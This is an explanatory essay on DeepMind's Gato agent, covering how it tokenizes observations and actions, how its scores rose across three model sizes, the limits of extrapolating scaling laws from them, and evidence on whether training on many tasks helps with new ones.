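# How DeepMind's Gato agent improved with model size, and whether generalist agents scale like language models

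## What Gato is and how it was trained

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in May 2022. It uses one set of weights to play Atari games, control simulated bodies, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and chat in a rudimentary way. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues applied the method behind large language models to actions as well as words. They compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), found that the larger ones scored higher, and concluded that by scaling up the same approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". Others disputed this almost immediately. Three sizes give little basis for extrapolation, and a network that has learned to copy hundreds of different experts may have learned a separate skill from each, with little that helps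 on a new task.

The public argument over Gato began on 13 May 2022 with an opinion piece at The Next Web, whose writer likened Gato to a games console that can store 600 different games. Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But the rest of his post, which appears in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, lists smarter memory, more modalities and new kinds of data among the things still to work on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the thread "scaling-über-alles". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought larger models would not be enough without new concepts, according to VentureBeat's *Is DeepMind's Gato the world's first AGI*. The Decoder reported that Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, saw little evidence in Gato that scaling alone would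 suffice. Most of this debate concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the range of human abilities, but Reed and colleagues had not promised that, and their own claim is narrower and easier to check against data.

### One timestep through the network

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To use one as an agent, DeepMind had to turn everything the agent perceives and does into tokens. In the simulated block-stacking task, for example, the network receives two 128 × 128 pixel camera images at each timestep, along with joint angles and the position of the gripper. It must output velocities for the arm and a command for the gripper.

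Gato splits each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, arranged in reading order. At full resolution, each camera's image yields 64 patches, so the two images take up 128 positions in the sequence. A small convolutional network turns each patch directly into a vector, without first converting it to an integer. The transformer takes all its input as vectors.

Joint angles are continuous numbers, so Gato has to convert them to integers. If values fall outside the range from −1 to 1, Gato first compresses them into it with mu-law encoding, a logarithmic method that keeps fine distinctions among small values. It then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A reading of 0.25 falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Gato adds the offset because the integers below 32,000 are used for text, which a standard tokenizer splits into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000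 subwords. Atari button presses are already integers between 0 and 1,023, and Gato uses them unchanged. They overlap with the text range, so the same integer can stand for part of a word in one sequence and a joystick move in another.

Each timestep contains the observation tokens, then a separator, then the action tokens. The transformer outputs probabilities for the first action token, and the program samples one and appends it to the sequence. They repeat this for each remaining token until the action is complete. The program then reverses the binning to turn the tokens back into velocities. The simulator moves the arm and returns new images and readings, and the next timestep begins.

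The transformer has a context window of 1,024 tokens. Images take up 128 tokens per timestep, so the window covers at most seven timesteps of a 400-step episode. DeepMind eased this limit slightly at run time with a memory mechanism that carries information forward from earlier windows, although the network was not trained with it.

Gato's input sequences don't name the task, even when dozens of tasks share the same body and controls, so DeepMind used prompts to identify it. A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode from the same expert on the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, which shows the goal. At test time, Gato by default starts with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration and has to infer from them what to do.

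### What the network learned to predict

Training adjusted the parameters to lower a single number, the loss. For one sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … it is

loss = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

where the sum runs over positions l, and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The factor m(l) is the mask. It equals 1 where the token is text or an action from the recorded expert, and 0 everywhere else.

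Gato learns to predict what an expert did after a given observation and, where there is text, which words follow. It receives images and joint readings as input but is not trained to predict them, so it does not learn to forecast what the world will look like after an action. Reed and colleagues mention predicting images as a possible extension.

For control tasks, this training is behaviour cloning, in which the model imitates recorded actions without learning from reward. The authors chose supervised training for simplicity, but they note that nothing in the design rules out reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error.

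### The data

DeepMind trained Gato on 596 control tasks and eight vision and language datasets, which together make up the 604 tasks usually quoted. The control tasks supplied 85.3% of the training samples. A little under half of the remaining 14.7% was plain text, and the rest combined images with captions, questions or web page text.

Most of the control data came from other AI systems. For each simulated environment, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a specialist agent whose performance was at or near the best then known, and recorded part of its experience during training. Because these recordings included poor early attempts, DeepMind kept only episodes whose return, the total reward collected, was at least 80% of the specialist's. It defined the specialist's return as its highest average over a run of consecutive episodes, so that one lucky episode could not determine the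 threshold.

The training run took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. It had 1 million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 524 billion tokens

The control data alone contains about 1.5 trillion tokens, far more than the 524 billion Gato processed in training. But Gato went through some datasets far more often than others, because DeepMind sampled roughly equally from the domains (families of related tasks) regardless of their size and gave extra weight to some of the better datasets. The number of passes through each dataset is approximately its share of the samples multiplied by 524 billion, divided by the number of tokens it contains.

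| Dataset | Tokens | Share of samples | Approximate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, extended set (28 games) | 0.565 billion | 10.0% | 93 |
| Atari, main set (51 games) | 1.26 billion | 9.5% | 40 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 3.39 billion | 8.96% | 14 |
| Block stacking, real robot | 0.98 billion | 1.33% | 7 |
| DM Lab (3D navigation) | 194 billion | 9.35% | 0.25 |
| DM Control Suite, "random large" | 791 billion | 3.04% | 0.02 |

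If the 80% filter removed some of the listed tokens, the repetition was even higher. Gato trained on its Atari recordings dozens of times but on only a small fraction of its largest dataset. Improving it with "more data" could therefore mean using more of the existing data in some domains and making new recordings in others.

*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still ranks Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks. (A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions.) The same paper calls the cost of training such policies from scratch a bottleneck, and describes a move towards building on existing image and text models.

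### The expert-normalized score

An Atari game may pay out thousands of points and a navigation task fewer than twenty, so raw returns cannot go into one average. Reed and colleagues put every task on a common scale, on which a policy that acts at random gets 0% and the expert that supplied the data gets 100%:

score = 100% × (Gato's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

If random play earns 10 points and the expert earns 110, Gato scores 50% by earning 60. DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and averaged the results. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks.

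Gato's scores are percentages of an expert's score, so interpreting them depends on how good the expert was. On seven of the 51 main Atari games, the expert played worse than an average person, so matching it would still be mediocre play. On other games the expert is far better than humans, and half its score may be impressive. The percentage measures how faithfully Gato reproduced the experts' behaviour, which is the aim of behaviour cloning, and is a less direct guide to the agent's general capability.

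### Scaling laws and trends

Reed and colleagues cited "scaling law trends" to support their prediction that performance would rise with scale. The phrase conflates two different things.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or performance from its size, its training data or its compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The loss on text that the models had not seen fell along a power law. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, a small gain but a regular one across six orders of magnitude in model size.

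Two months before Gato, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, also at DeepMind, put size and data into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the added loss from finite training. The authors estimated the five constants from more than 400 models. They then predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, would do better if it used the same compute to train on about four times as much data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

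The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the reported error margins were too narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Gopher has a smaller size penalty (0.05 against 0.08), but this is outweighed by its larger data penalty (0.13 against 0.08). The corrected fit also supports the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla followed.

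Researchers have since become more careful about extrapolating such formulas. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The formula had described the full dataset well, but its predictions for the runs left out were noticeably worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 small runs each, and the resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ between training regimes.

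Still, a fitted law can fail in this way only because it makes numerical predictions. Reed and colleagues called their comparison a scaling-law analysis, but they reported only an upward trend across three model sizes. The next larger model will probably score higher too, but the trend can't be used to predict by how much, or how long the gains will continue. Three sizes were also too few to test a fitted law. The simplest version of Hoffmann's formula, a power law in model size with a floor, has three free constants, so three points would fix all of them and leave no run to test the result.

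Hoffmann and colleagues also trained their language models for less than one pass through their text, whereas Gato went through its Atari recordings dozens of times. Their formula therefore gives no direct estimate of how a larger Gato would have performed.

### Why Gato stopped at 1.18 billion parameters

DeepMind had trained far larger networks, such as Gopher, but the need to control a real robot in real time limited Gato's size. The block-stacking arm takes 20 commands a second and keeps moving while the network computes, so the network has 0.05 seconds to produce each command. Larger networks take longer. Even at 1.18 billion parameters, and with the context cut from 1,024 tokens to a single timestep, the model overran the deadline by about 0.01 seconds. Reed and colleagues expected better hardware and architectures to let larger models run in real time.

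Gato's training run was very long for such a small network, at about 444 tokens per parameter compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. If that rule held for control data, which nobody had shown, the same compute would have been better spent training a model of about 5.6 billion parameters on 111 billion tokens. But the rule minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small language models far past the ratio because they are cheaper to use. DeepMind had a stricter reason to keep Gato small, because it had to choose actions 20 times a second.

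That deadline applied only to the physical arm. Nearly all of Gato's control tasks were simulated, and a simulator can pause between actions for as long as the network needs. DeepMind could have trained a larger version for those tasks alone to add a fourth point to the comparison, but the paper doesn't report one.

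## What the comparison of three model sizes measured

Reed and colleagues compared Gato with two smaller networks of the same general design. They trained all three with the same batch size and sequence length. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, followed the same million-step schedule in each network but peaked at a different value.

| | 79M | 364M | 1.18B (Gato) |
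|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Width of each layer | 768 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 6,600 | about 1,440 | about 444 |
| Compute relative to the smallest | 1 | 4.6 | 15 |

The last two rows assume that each network ran for the full million steps.

The three networks differed in shape and learning rate as well as size. The step from 79 to 364 million parameters doubled the width and added four layers, while the step to 1.18 billion doubled the number of layers and increased the width by only a third. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's shape matters little once its size is fixed, so this difference is probably harmless. The learning rate is more concerning, because the middle network's peak rate was twice that of the other two and a poor choice for one network would distort the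 trend across sizes. Reed and colleagues do not explain why they used a different rate.

### A score averaged twice

During training, Reed and colleagues repeatedly tested each network on the control tasks and reduced the results to one number. They averaged the expert-normalized scores within each domain, then averaged across domains. When they plotted this number against the tokens processed so far, the larger networks scored higher at equal token counts. They published the curves without a table of values, and gave scores by domain only for the finished Gato:

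| Domain | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab (3D navigation) | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| DM Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite, from joint states | 30 | 63.6% |
| Modular RL (walking bodies) | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen (generated video games) | 16 | 60.8% |
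| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, extended set | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, from pixels | 28 | 26.3% |

The plain average of these 12 domains is 65%. Averaging over their 542 tasks would give 76%, because DM Lab supplies nearly half of the tasks and Gato does well on them. Averaging by domain seems better, since most DM Lab levels share almost the same map and many differ mainly in wall colours or lighting.

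Still, the weighting in this average is partly arbitrary. Sokoban is a single task and counts as much as all of DM Lab, while Atari and the Control Suite each count twice because DeepMind split them in two. Merging each pair would raise the average to 69%. The size comparison also covered domains missing from this table, so its final value for Gato may not be 65%.

Without scores by domain for the smaller networks, we cannot tell where the extra parameters helped. Gato had little left to gain on BabyAI and DM Lab. The main Atari set and the pixel version of the Control Suite account for about a third of the total gap to 100%. Size may not be the only obstacle there, because images quickly fill Gato's window of 1,024 tokens, and adding parameters does not lengthen it.

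There is some evidence from Atari that capacity mattered. DeepMind trained another 1.18-billion-parameter network on the 51 main games alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. Gato had gone through the recordings of these games about 40 times, so a lack of exposure probably does not explain the gap. The more likely explanation is that Gato had to use the same parameters for hundreds of other tasks. A network of only 79 million parameters, trained on Meta-World's 50 tasks alone, succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across them.

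On this reading, Gato's scores rose with model size partly because larger models had more capacity for hundreds of separate skills. That is a good reason to expect a larger Gato to score higher, but the gains would shrink as each skill approached its expert's level.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the explainer *DeepMind's generalist AI Gato* argued that scaling alone would not take an imitator past its experts on diverse tasks. A commenter replied that an imitator can avoid its experts' occasional slips, or combine one player's opening with another's endgame. Gato did overtake its expert at block stacking after fine-tuning (further training on a little data for one task), so 100% of the expert's score is not a hard limit. But DeepMind's training data included episodes with as little as 80% of the expert's return, so even an agent that imitated the data perfectly could score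 below 100%. If scores levelled off near there as networks grew, the cause might be the behaviour being imitated rather than the networks.

### What three points can support

Three scores are just enough to fix the constants of a power law with a ceiling. How unreliable its predictions can be is easiest to see with invented scores. Suppose the three networks had finished at 45%, 57% and 65%, and take the curve

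score = C − A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters and C is the ceiling. The table gives the ceiling, and the prediction for a network 100 times the size of Gato, when only the middle score changes.

| Invented score of the 364M network | Fitted ceiling C | Predicted score at 118 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 125% | 88% |
| 58% | 84% | 79% |
| 59% | 74% | 73% |

Changing the middle model's score by one point moves the estimated ceiling by 41 points, and chance could easily produce a one-point error. DeepMind tested the finished Gato 50 times per task, and two of the 12 domains contain just one task. If each run on those two tasks either succeeds or fails, each score has a standard error of about 7 points. Those two errors alone add about 0.8 points of uncertainty to the 12-domain average.

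Differences between training runs would add to this. Reed and colleagues evaluated only one model at each size, because repeating the full set of tests with several would have taken too many resources. They compared different models on parts of the benchmark and found no statistically significant variation. The three networks are therefore probably ranked correctly, but extrapolating from them requires far more precision than ranking them.

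Reed and colleagues tested each of the three networks many times during training, so each published curve has many points. But all the points on a curve come from the same network, so they help little in predicting how a network of another size would perform.

### Equal tokens, unequal compute

At equal token counts, the largest network had used about 15 times as much compute as the smallest. In Hoffmann's formula for language models, a larger network always has a lower loss for the same number of tokens, so Gato's improvement with size was not very surprising. The choice of size is harder for a developer with a fixed amount of compute, because the compute used to train the smallest network on all 524 billion tokens would have trained the largest on only 35 billion.

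The published curves do not show which of the two would perform better. At 35 billion tokens, the largest network was about 67,000 steps into its million-step schedule, and its learning rate was still near the peak. If DeepMind had planned to stop there, it would have lowered the rate by then, and the network would probably have scored better.

It is also unclear how Hoffmann's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter applies to Gato, which trained on 444 per parameter. Hoffmann's models predicted all of their training text, but Gato predicts only text and actions. One timestep of block stacking contains 5 action tokens, 128 image patches and the joint readings, so fewer than 4% of its tokens are prediction targets. Every token of plain text is a target, and plain text made up 6.7% of the training samples, or about 35 billion tokens, which alone comes to 30 per parameter.

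The ratio is between 30 and 444, depending on what one counts. Even the low end is above 20, which is consistent with Gato having too few parameters rather than too little training, if the rule holds for control at all.

### Why loss was a poor guide

Scaling laws for language models predict loss, whereas the Gato comparison measured return. Reed and colleagues did not report loss on held-out data because a lower loss did not reliably go with a higher return on tasks left out of training.

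A small drop in loss can accompany a large rise in success rate. In Sokoban, for example, some moves are irreversible, and one mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a puzzle requires 100 such moves. An agent that gets each one right with probability 0.99 will solve it 37% of the time, and at 0.999 it will solve it 90% of the time. The loss on those moves falls by only 0.009 per token, which would barely change an average over hundreds of tasks.

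Even if Gato's loss had followed a perfect power law, DeepMind would have needed a second law to predict return from loss. Later researchers did fit power laws for agents in games and robotics.

### Adapting to new blocks

Reed and colleagues also compared how well the three sizes adapted to new block shapes. The block-stacking benchmark's training data excludes five sets of three shapes. The researchers fine-tuned each network on demonstrations with these blocks and measured how often it succeeded in simulation.

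The full Gato matched the expert after only 10 demonstrations. It did best with 100 or 1,000, outperforming the expert, and slightly worse with 5,000. The 79-million-parameter network was clearly worse than the others, and larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations. The exception was the 364-million-parameter network, which did worse after fine-tuning on a single episode because it overfitted, learning the peculiarities of that episode instead of the task. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 training steps of 64 sequences each, enough to go through one 400-step episode roughly 10,000 times.

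According to the fine-tuning protocol, each score is the highest a network reached at any stage, after smoothing over five successive tests. This overstates every network's performance, but probably not by enough to create a clear gap between them.

This result matters more for building a general-purpose agent than the scores on training tasks do, because a useful agent has to learn new tasks from a few examples. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network can make better use of what it learned from diverse data. But the training data already contained 387,000 simulated episodes of the same stacking task with other shapes, so the larger network may instead have learned stacking better. Separating the two explanations would require varying the training data at several model sizes, and DeepMind varied it only at 364 million parameters.

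### The argument over extrapolation

Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato would improve at every task, including dialogue, with more parameters, data and compute. When they compared model sizes, they did not score dialogue or vary the amount or variety of recorded data. For those parts of the prediction, they relied on past results from language models.

De Freitas went much further in his "Game is Over!" thread, which The Next Web reproduced. "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote, adding that research on problems such as longer memory was needed but "philosophy about symbols" was not. Results from three Gato networks could be consistent with this forecast about a whole research programme, but could not confirm it.

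A commenter under *DeepMind's generalist AI Gato* offered a better defence. When another reader pointed out that Gato was generally no better than specialized agents, the commenter replied that OpenAI's early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, often weren't either. The commenter thought it mattered more whether the approach scaled and whether its problems were easy to overcome. There was also plenty of room to go bigger, since the explainer cites an estimate that Gato cost about $50,000 to train, compared with more than $11 million for Google's language model PaLM.

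The comparison with GPT is a fair answer to critics who dismissed Gato for its scores, but it assumes that there would be as much new data for Gato's successors as there was for GPT's. GPT's developers could collect text from the web, whereas most of Gato's recordings came from specialist agents that DeepMind first had to train. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no web-scale dataset of control tasks existed. They hoped to use online video for training, and pointed out that a trained specialist can generate unlimited recordings. However, those recordings only cover tasks that some agent has already mastered.

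In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus objected that success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest. He cited errors that larger networks had not eliminated, such as an image generator's failure to draw a red cube on top of a blue one, and argued that critics had described the same kinds of failure in 1988. His logical point is sound, especially as an objection to predicting general intelligence from results on 604 chosen tasks. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that a somewhat larger Gato would do somewhat better on the same tasks.

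Shanahan was less certain either way. According to The Decoder's *Is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence*, he wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," and was glad that DeepMind was working in several directions. He was unsure whether scale would produce human-level generalization, and average performance on the training tasks is poor evidence on that question.

### What happened to the bet on scale

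In July 2022 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Gato could be "scaled up massively" and that the company was in the middle of doing so, according to a transcript posted by the writer gwern. DeepMind does not appear to have published a larger Gato since, which would have added a fourth model size to the comparison.

General agents have nevertheless improved a great deal. The evaluation organization METR tracks them by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of these tasks doubled every four months in METR's original data. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it expects to take people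 far longer, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Marcus's 2022 claim that no AI was remotely close to reasoning about an arbitrary problem now looks wrong, but his warning about induction has proved more accurate. Newsroom America describes weaker results on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

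De Freitas can claim some credit for betting on scale, but Gato's training method is harder to credit. Today's leading agents began as language models trained on vast amounts of text. Their developers then used reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Gato instead learned by imitating recordings of specialists, with a separate set for each task. METR's tests measure abilities relevant to AI research and development, so they don't show how much a larger Gato would have improved at controlling a robot arm or playing Atari.

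## Whether training on many tasks helps with new ones

Reed and colleagues hypothesized that an agent trained on enough tasks "can be adapted with little extra data" to many others. This depends on transfer, the effect that training on some tasks has on performance at others. Without transfer, each new task would take as much work as the last, because someone would have to train another expert, record its behavior, and fit another skill into the network. A larger network could then hold more skills, but it wouldn't learn new ones any faster.

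There are two gains to measure here, and they are easy to mix up. Write "pretraining" for the main training run, before any fine-tuning, and suppose that every network then gets the same demonstrations of a new task:

gain from pretraining = score after training on everything − score with no pretraining

gain from breadth = score after training on everything − score after training on related tasks only

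The case for a generalist agent depends on how much training on many tasks improves performance. If it doesn't help at all, a developer who wants a robot to stack blocks can leave Atari games out of the training data and the robot will perform just as well.

### Four tasks left out of training

DeepMind kept all the data for four tasks out of Gato's training to see how well it would learn them later. Ideally, Gato would have learned each task from a demonstration in its prompt, as language models do. But in early tests on new environments, it did not do significantly better with a demonstration than with no prompt. Reed and colleagues attributed this to Gato's short context window.

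DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned Gato on each new task. For each task, they kept the 2,000 best episodes, drew 1,000 of them at random, then drew 100 of those, and continued down to 10, 5, 3 and 1. They repeated the whole draw three times. To save compute, they used the 364-million-parameter network, in four versions: one pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on data from the new task's domain, one pretrained only on text and images ("no control data"), and one that started from random parameters.

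| Held-out task | Did all the data beat same-domain data? | Did text and images alone beat no pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up (DM Control Suite) | Yes | No difference |
| Assembly (Meta-World robot arm) | Yes, by a smaller margin | No, they hurt |
| Collecting apples in order (DM Lab) | No difference | Yes |
| Boxing (Atari) | Both lost to no pretraining | No, they hurt |

Cartpole and assembly are the two tasks where training on many domains helped. Neither uses images, so the network receives only a short list of numbers at each timestep. Less repetition of the training data could also explain the assembly result. If the same-domain version trained for the same million steps as Gato, it went through the small Meta-World dataset about 155 times, compared with 14 times for the version trained on all domains. The other domains may have helped by reducing this repetition, without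 teaching the network anything about assembly.

The DM Lab result is less discouraging than it looks, because the same-domain version already came close to the maximum reward of 19, which left extra data almost no room to help. Training on text and images did help, and Reed and colleagues suggest this is because DM Lab's pictures look fairly natural, so practice at captioning photographs carries over.

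On Boxing, the same-domain version did worse than a network with no pretraining, even though it had trained on dozens of other Atari games. The authors hypothesize that Boxing looks very different from the other training data. They also cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in controls and strategy as well as in appearance. That seems the better explanation, and it is worrying for a generalist agent because it means that training on one task can help little with another, even when both use the same console and button layout.

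Oliver Sourbut, deliberately playing devil's advocate in his post *Gato's Generalisation*, concluded from these experiments that fine-tuning is fast when pretraining included closely related tasks, slow when it did not, and slower still when it included distracting ones. This fits boxing and most of the results for text and images, but it understates the benefit in cartpole, where adding other domains to the Control Suite data improved the result. His objection to the sample size is harder to answer, because four held-out tasks are very few for a claim about general adaptation, and a single Atari game can't show whether boxing is typical.

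### Stacking blocks with and without the other data

In an appendix, Reed and colleagues report the same kind of comparison on simulated block stacking, again with 364 million parameters. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. It matched a strong offline reinforcement learning baseline after one fine-tuning episode and beat that baseline with more episodes. Even a network pretrained only on the DM Control Suite, which contains no block stacking, did better than the network trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after many episodes of it.

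Training on many tasks hurt performance on the task closest to practical robotics. DeepMind's researchers think Gato "at current scale" gives up some efficiency on a single task in exchange for generality. A larger network might not lose that efficiency.

A different stacking experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers set a new goal, blue on green, and spent 2 hours and 45 minutes guiding the real arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations. The full-size Gato, fine-tuned on these and some simulated ones, succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It moved towards the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

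The very large gap is a gain from pretraining. The experiment can't measure how much training on many tasks contributed, because it did not include a version pretrained only on data from the same domain. The new task mostly requires knowing how to grasp a block and set it down, and Gato could have learned all of that from its stacking data. The two stacking results are therefore compatible, because stacking data helps a great deal with stacking and the rest of the training mixture may add nothing.

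### What the Atari specialist shows

DeepMind's 1.18-billion-parameter Atari specialist beat the average human on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. This gap measures a different effect: how much sharing a network across tasks lowers performance on those already in the training data. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. They also mention offline reinforcement learning as a way to bring performance closer to that of the original experts.

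Capacity probably explains much of the gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The specialist trained only on Atari, while 9.5% of Gato's training samples came from the same 51 games. If the runs were equally long, the specialist would have seen about ten times as much Atari data. Gato saw plenty too, but two networks aren't enough to show how much of the gap this difference explains. A cleaner experiment would give a larger Gato the same Atari exposure, or stop the specialist once it had processed as many Atari tokens as Gato.

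If limited capacity is the only reason Gato plays Atari worse than the specialist, a big enough Gato would match the specialist, because its hundreds of other tasks would no longer interfere. That would be useful, but it would not mean that learning to stack blocks had made Gato better at Atari. Evidence of that would be Gato outperforming a specialist of the same size.

The best hint in the original results that training on many tasks helps comes from BabyAI. On its hardest level, BossLevel, Gato scored 75%. Two published agents trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90%, each with a million demonstrations. DeepMind had collected only 100,000 episodes per level, so Gato nearly matched the weaker specialist with at most a tenth of the demonstrations. Training on the other 45 levels may have compensated for the smaller number of demonstrations, but Gato is also a different kind of network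 from those agents, which could affect the comparison. Any help from other tasks most likely came from other BabyAI levels.

### Is Gato just a collection of specialists?

After Gato's release, one critic argued online that DeepMind had only distilled many policies into a single network, meaning it had trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of existing ones. On this view, Gato is no more of a generalist than a cloud folder containing all the original agents and a short script that picks which one to run.

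Anyone with a new task could fine-tune the specialist that DeepMind had trained for the most similar old task, instead of using Gato. The critic thought Gato ought to beat this baseline. The nearest thing to it in the experiments of Reed and colleagues is the same-domain versions, which did better than Gato on block stacking and worse on cartpole and assembly.

Sourbut reached a similar conclusion. Each domain has a recognizable format, such as the number of image patches per timestep or the positions of the joint readings. He guessed that the network might identify the domain from that format in its early layers, then use largely separate skills for each one. He proposed checking how many layers it takes before a simple classifier can tell the tasks apart, and whether this suddenly becomes easy at some depth.

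In one relevant plot, Reed and colleagues averaged the network's internal activity at layer 12 of 24 over short stretches of episodes from 11 tasks, then projected the results onto two dimensions. Episodes of the same task clustered together, and tasks from the same domain were near each other. Cartpole swing-up, which the network had never trained on, appeared next to another Control Suite task. Both Sourbut's switching mechanism and the reuse of general knowledge about moving bodies would produce clusters like these, so the plot doesn't distinguish between them.

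Gato may not be very efficient even as storage. Sourbut points out that DQN, an earlier DeepMind agent that learned each Atari game separately, needed little more than a million parameters per game. At a million each, specialists for all 596 of Gato's control tasks would total about 600 million parameters, half of Gato's size. The comparison is rough because DeepMind's newer experts may have been larger than DQN. Sourbut wanted to see the experts' actual sizes and running costs compared with Gato's, and expected Gato to do badly.

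Defenders had two main replies. One was that specialists are not always available to fine-tune. Recordings can come from people, from slow search programs, or from agents that their owners have deleted or won't share. An expert may also depend on information that will be missing when the agent is put to use. For example, the program that generated Gato's BabyAI demonstrations uses extra information about the level to work out optimal solutions. The program can't run without that information, but a network can learn from its recordings to act on ordinary observations.

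This reply refutes the claim that a collection of specialist agents would always do the same job as a generalist. It doesn't settle whether training on many tasks helps, because a developer with recordings from people could still train on only the relevant recordings.

The other reply was that significant transfer should appear once models are larger and train for longer on more tasks. The critic accepted that this might happen, but noted that the same compute could be used to train a model only on related data, and expected the best mixture to include more than one task but not all of them. Gato's ablations support that expectation for a network of 364 million parameters, but don't show whether it holds for larger ones.

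Optimists who expected training on many tasks to help with new ones have turned out to be largely right about agents that work through text and code, because today's leading agents take on tasks that nobody recorded an expert doing. But the text these agents train on is closely related to those tasks, since it includes instructions, programs and explanations. Robot arms are a harder test because web pages don't contain the joint velocities used to control them.

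### A Gato trained only on robot arms

A year after Gato, DeepMind researchers trained the same architecture on robot manipulation instead of a mixture of games, chat and simulated bodies (*RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023). Their network also had 1.18 billion parameters, and they trained it on 240 tasks using simulated and real arms of several types. They specified each task with a picture of the finished result instead of a demonstration. They also trained the network to predict what its cameras would show five timesteps later, an extension the Gato paper had left for future work, and found that this improved performance.

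The blue-on-green task allows a fairly direct comparison with Gato. For this test, Bousmalis and colleagues trained a restricted version of their agent on 98 stacking and building tasks that did not include blue-on-green stacking on the real robot.

| Pretraining | Demonstrations of the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.5% |
| Gato's full mixture | 500 | 60% |
| Stacking and building only | 100 | 82% |
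| Stacking and building only | 500 | 88% |

RoboCat, the more narrowly trained network, did clearly better than Gato with a fifth of the demonstrations. This is consistent with the stacking ablation, and here the comparison used full-size models and a real arm. But the two agents differ in more than their data, since RoboCat also uses a goal image, predicts future images and has a different image encoder. That encoder had also trained on images from Gato's control tasks, including Atari, so RoboCat's vision still drew on some of that broader data.

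The training mixture made little difference on a standard stacking benchmark with plentiful data for the blocks used. RoboCat succeeded 80% of the time, a specialist 79% and Gato 78%. Pretraining on related tasks helps mainly when demonstrations of the new task are scarce.

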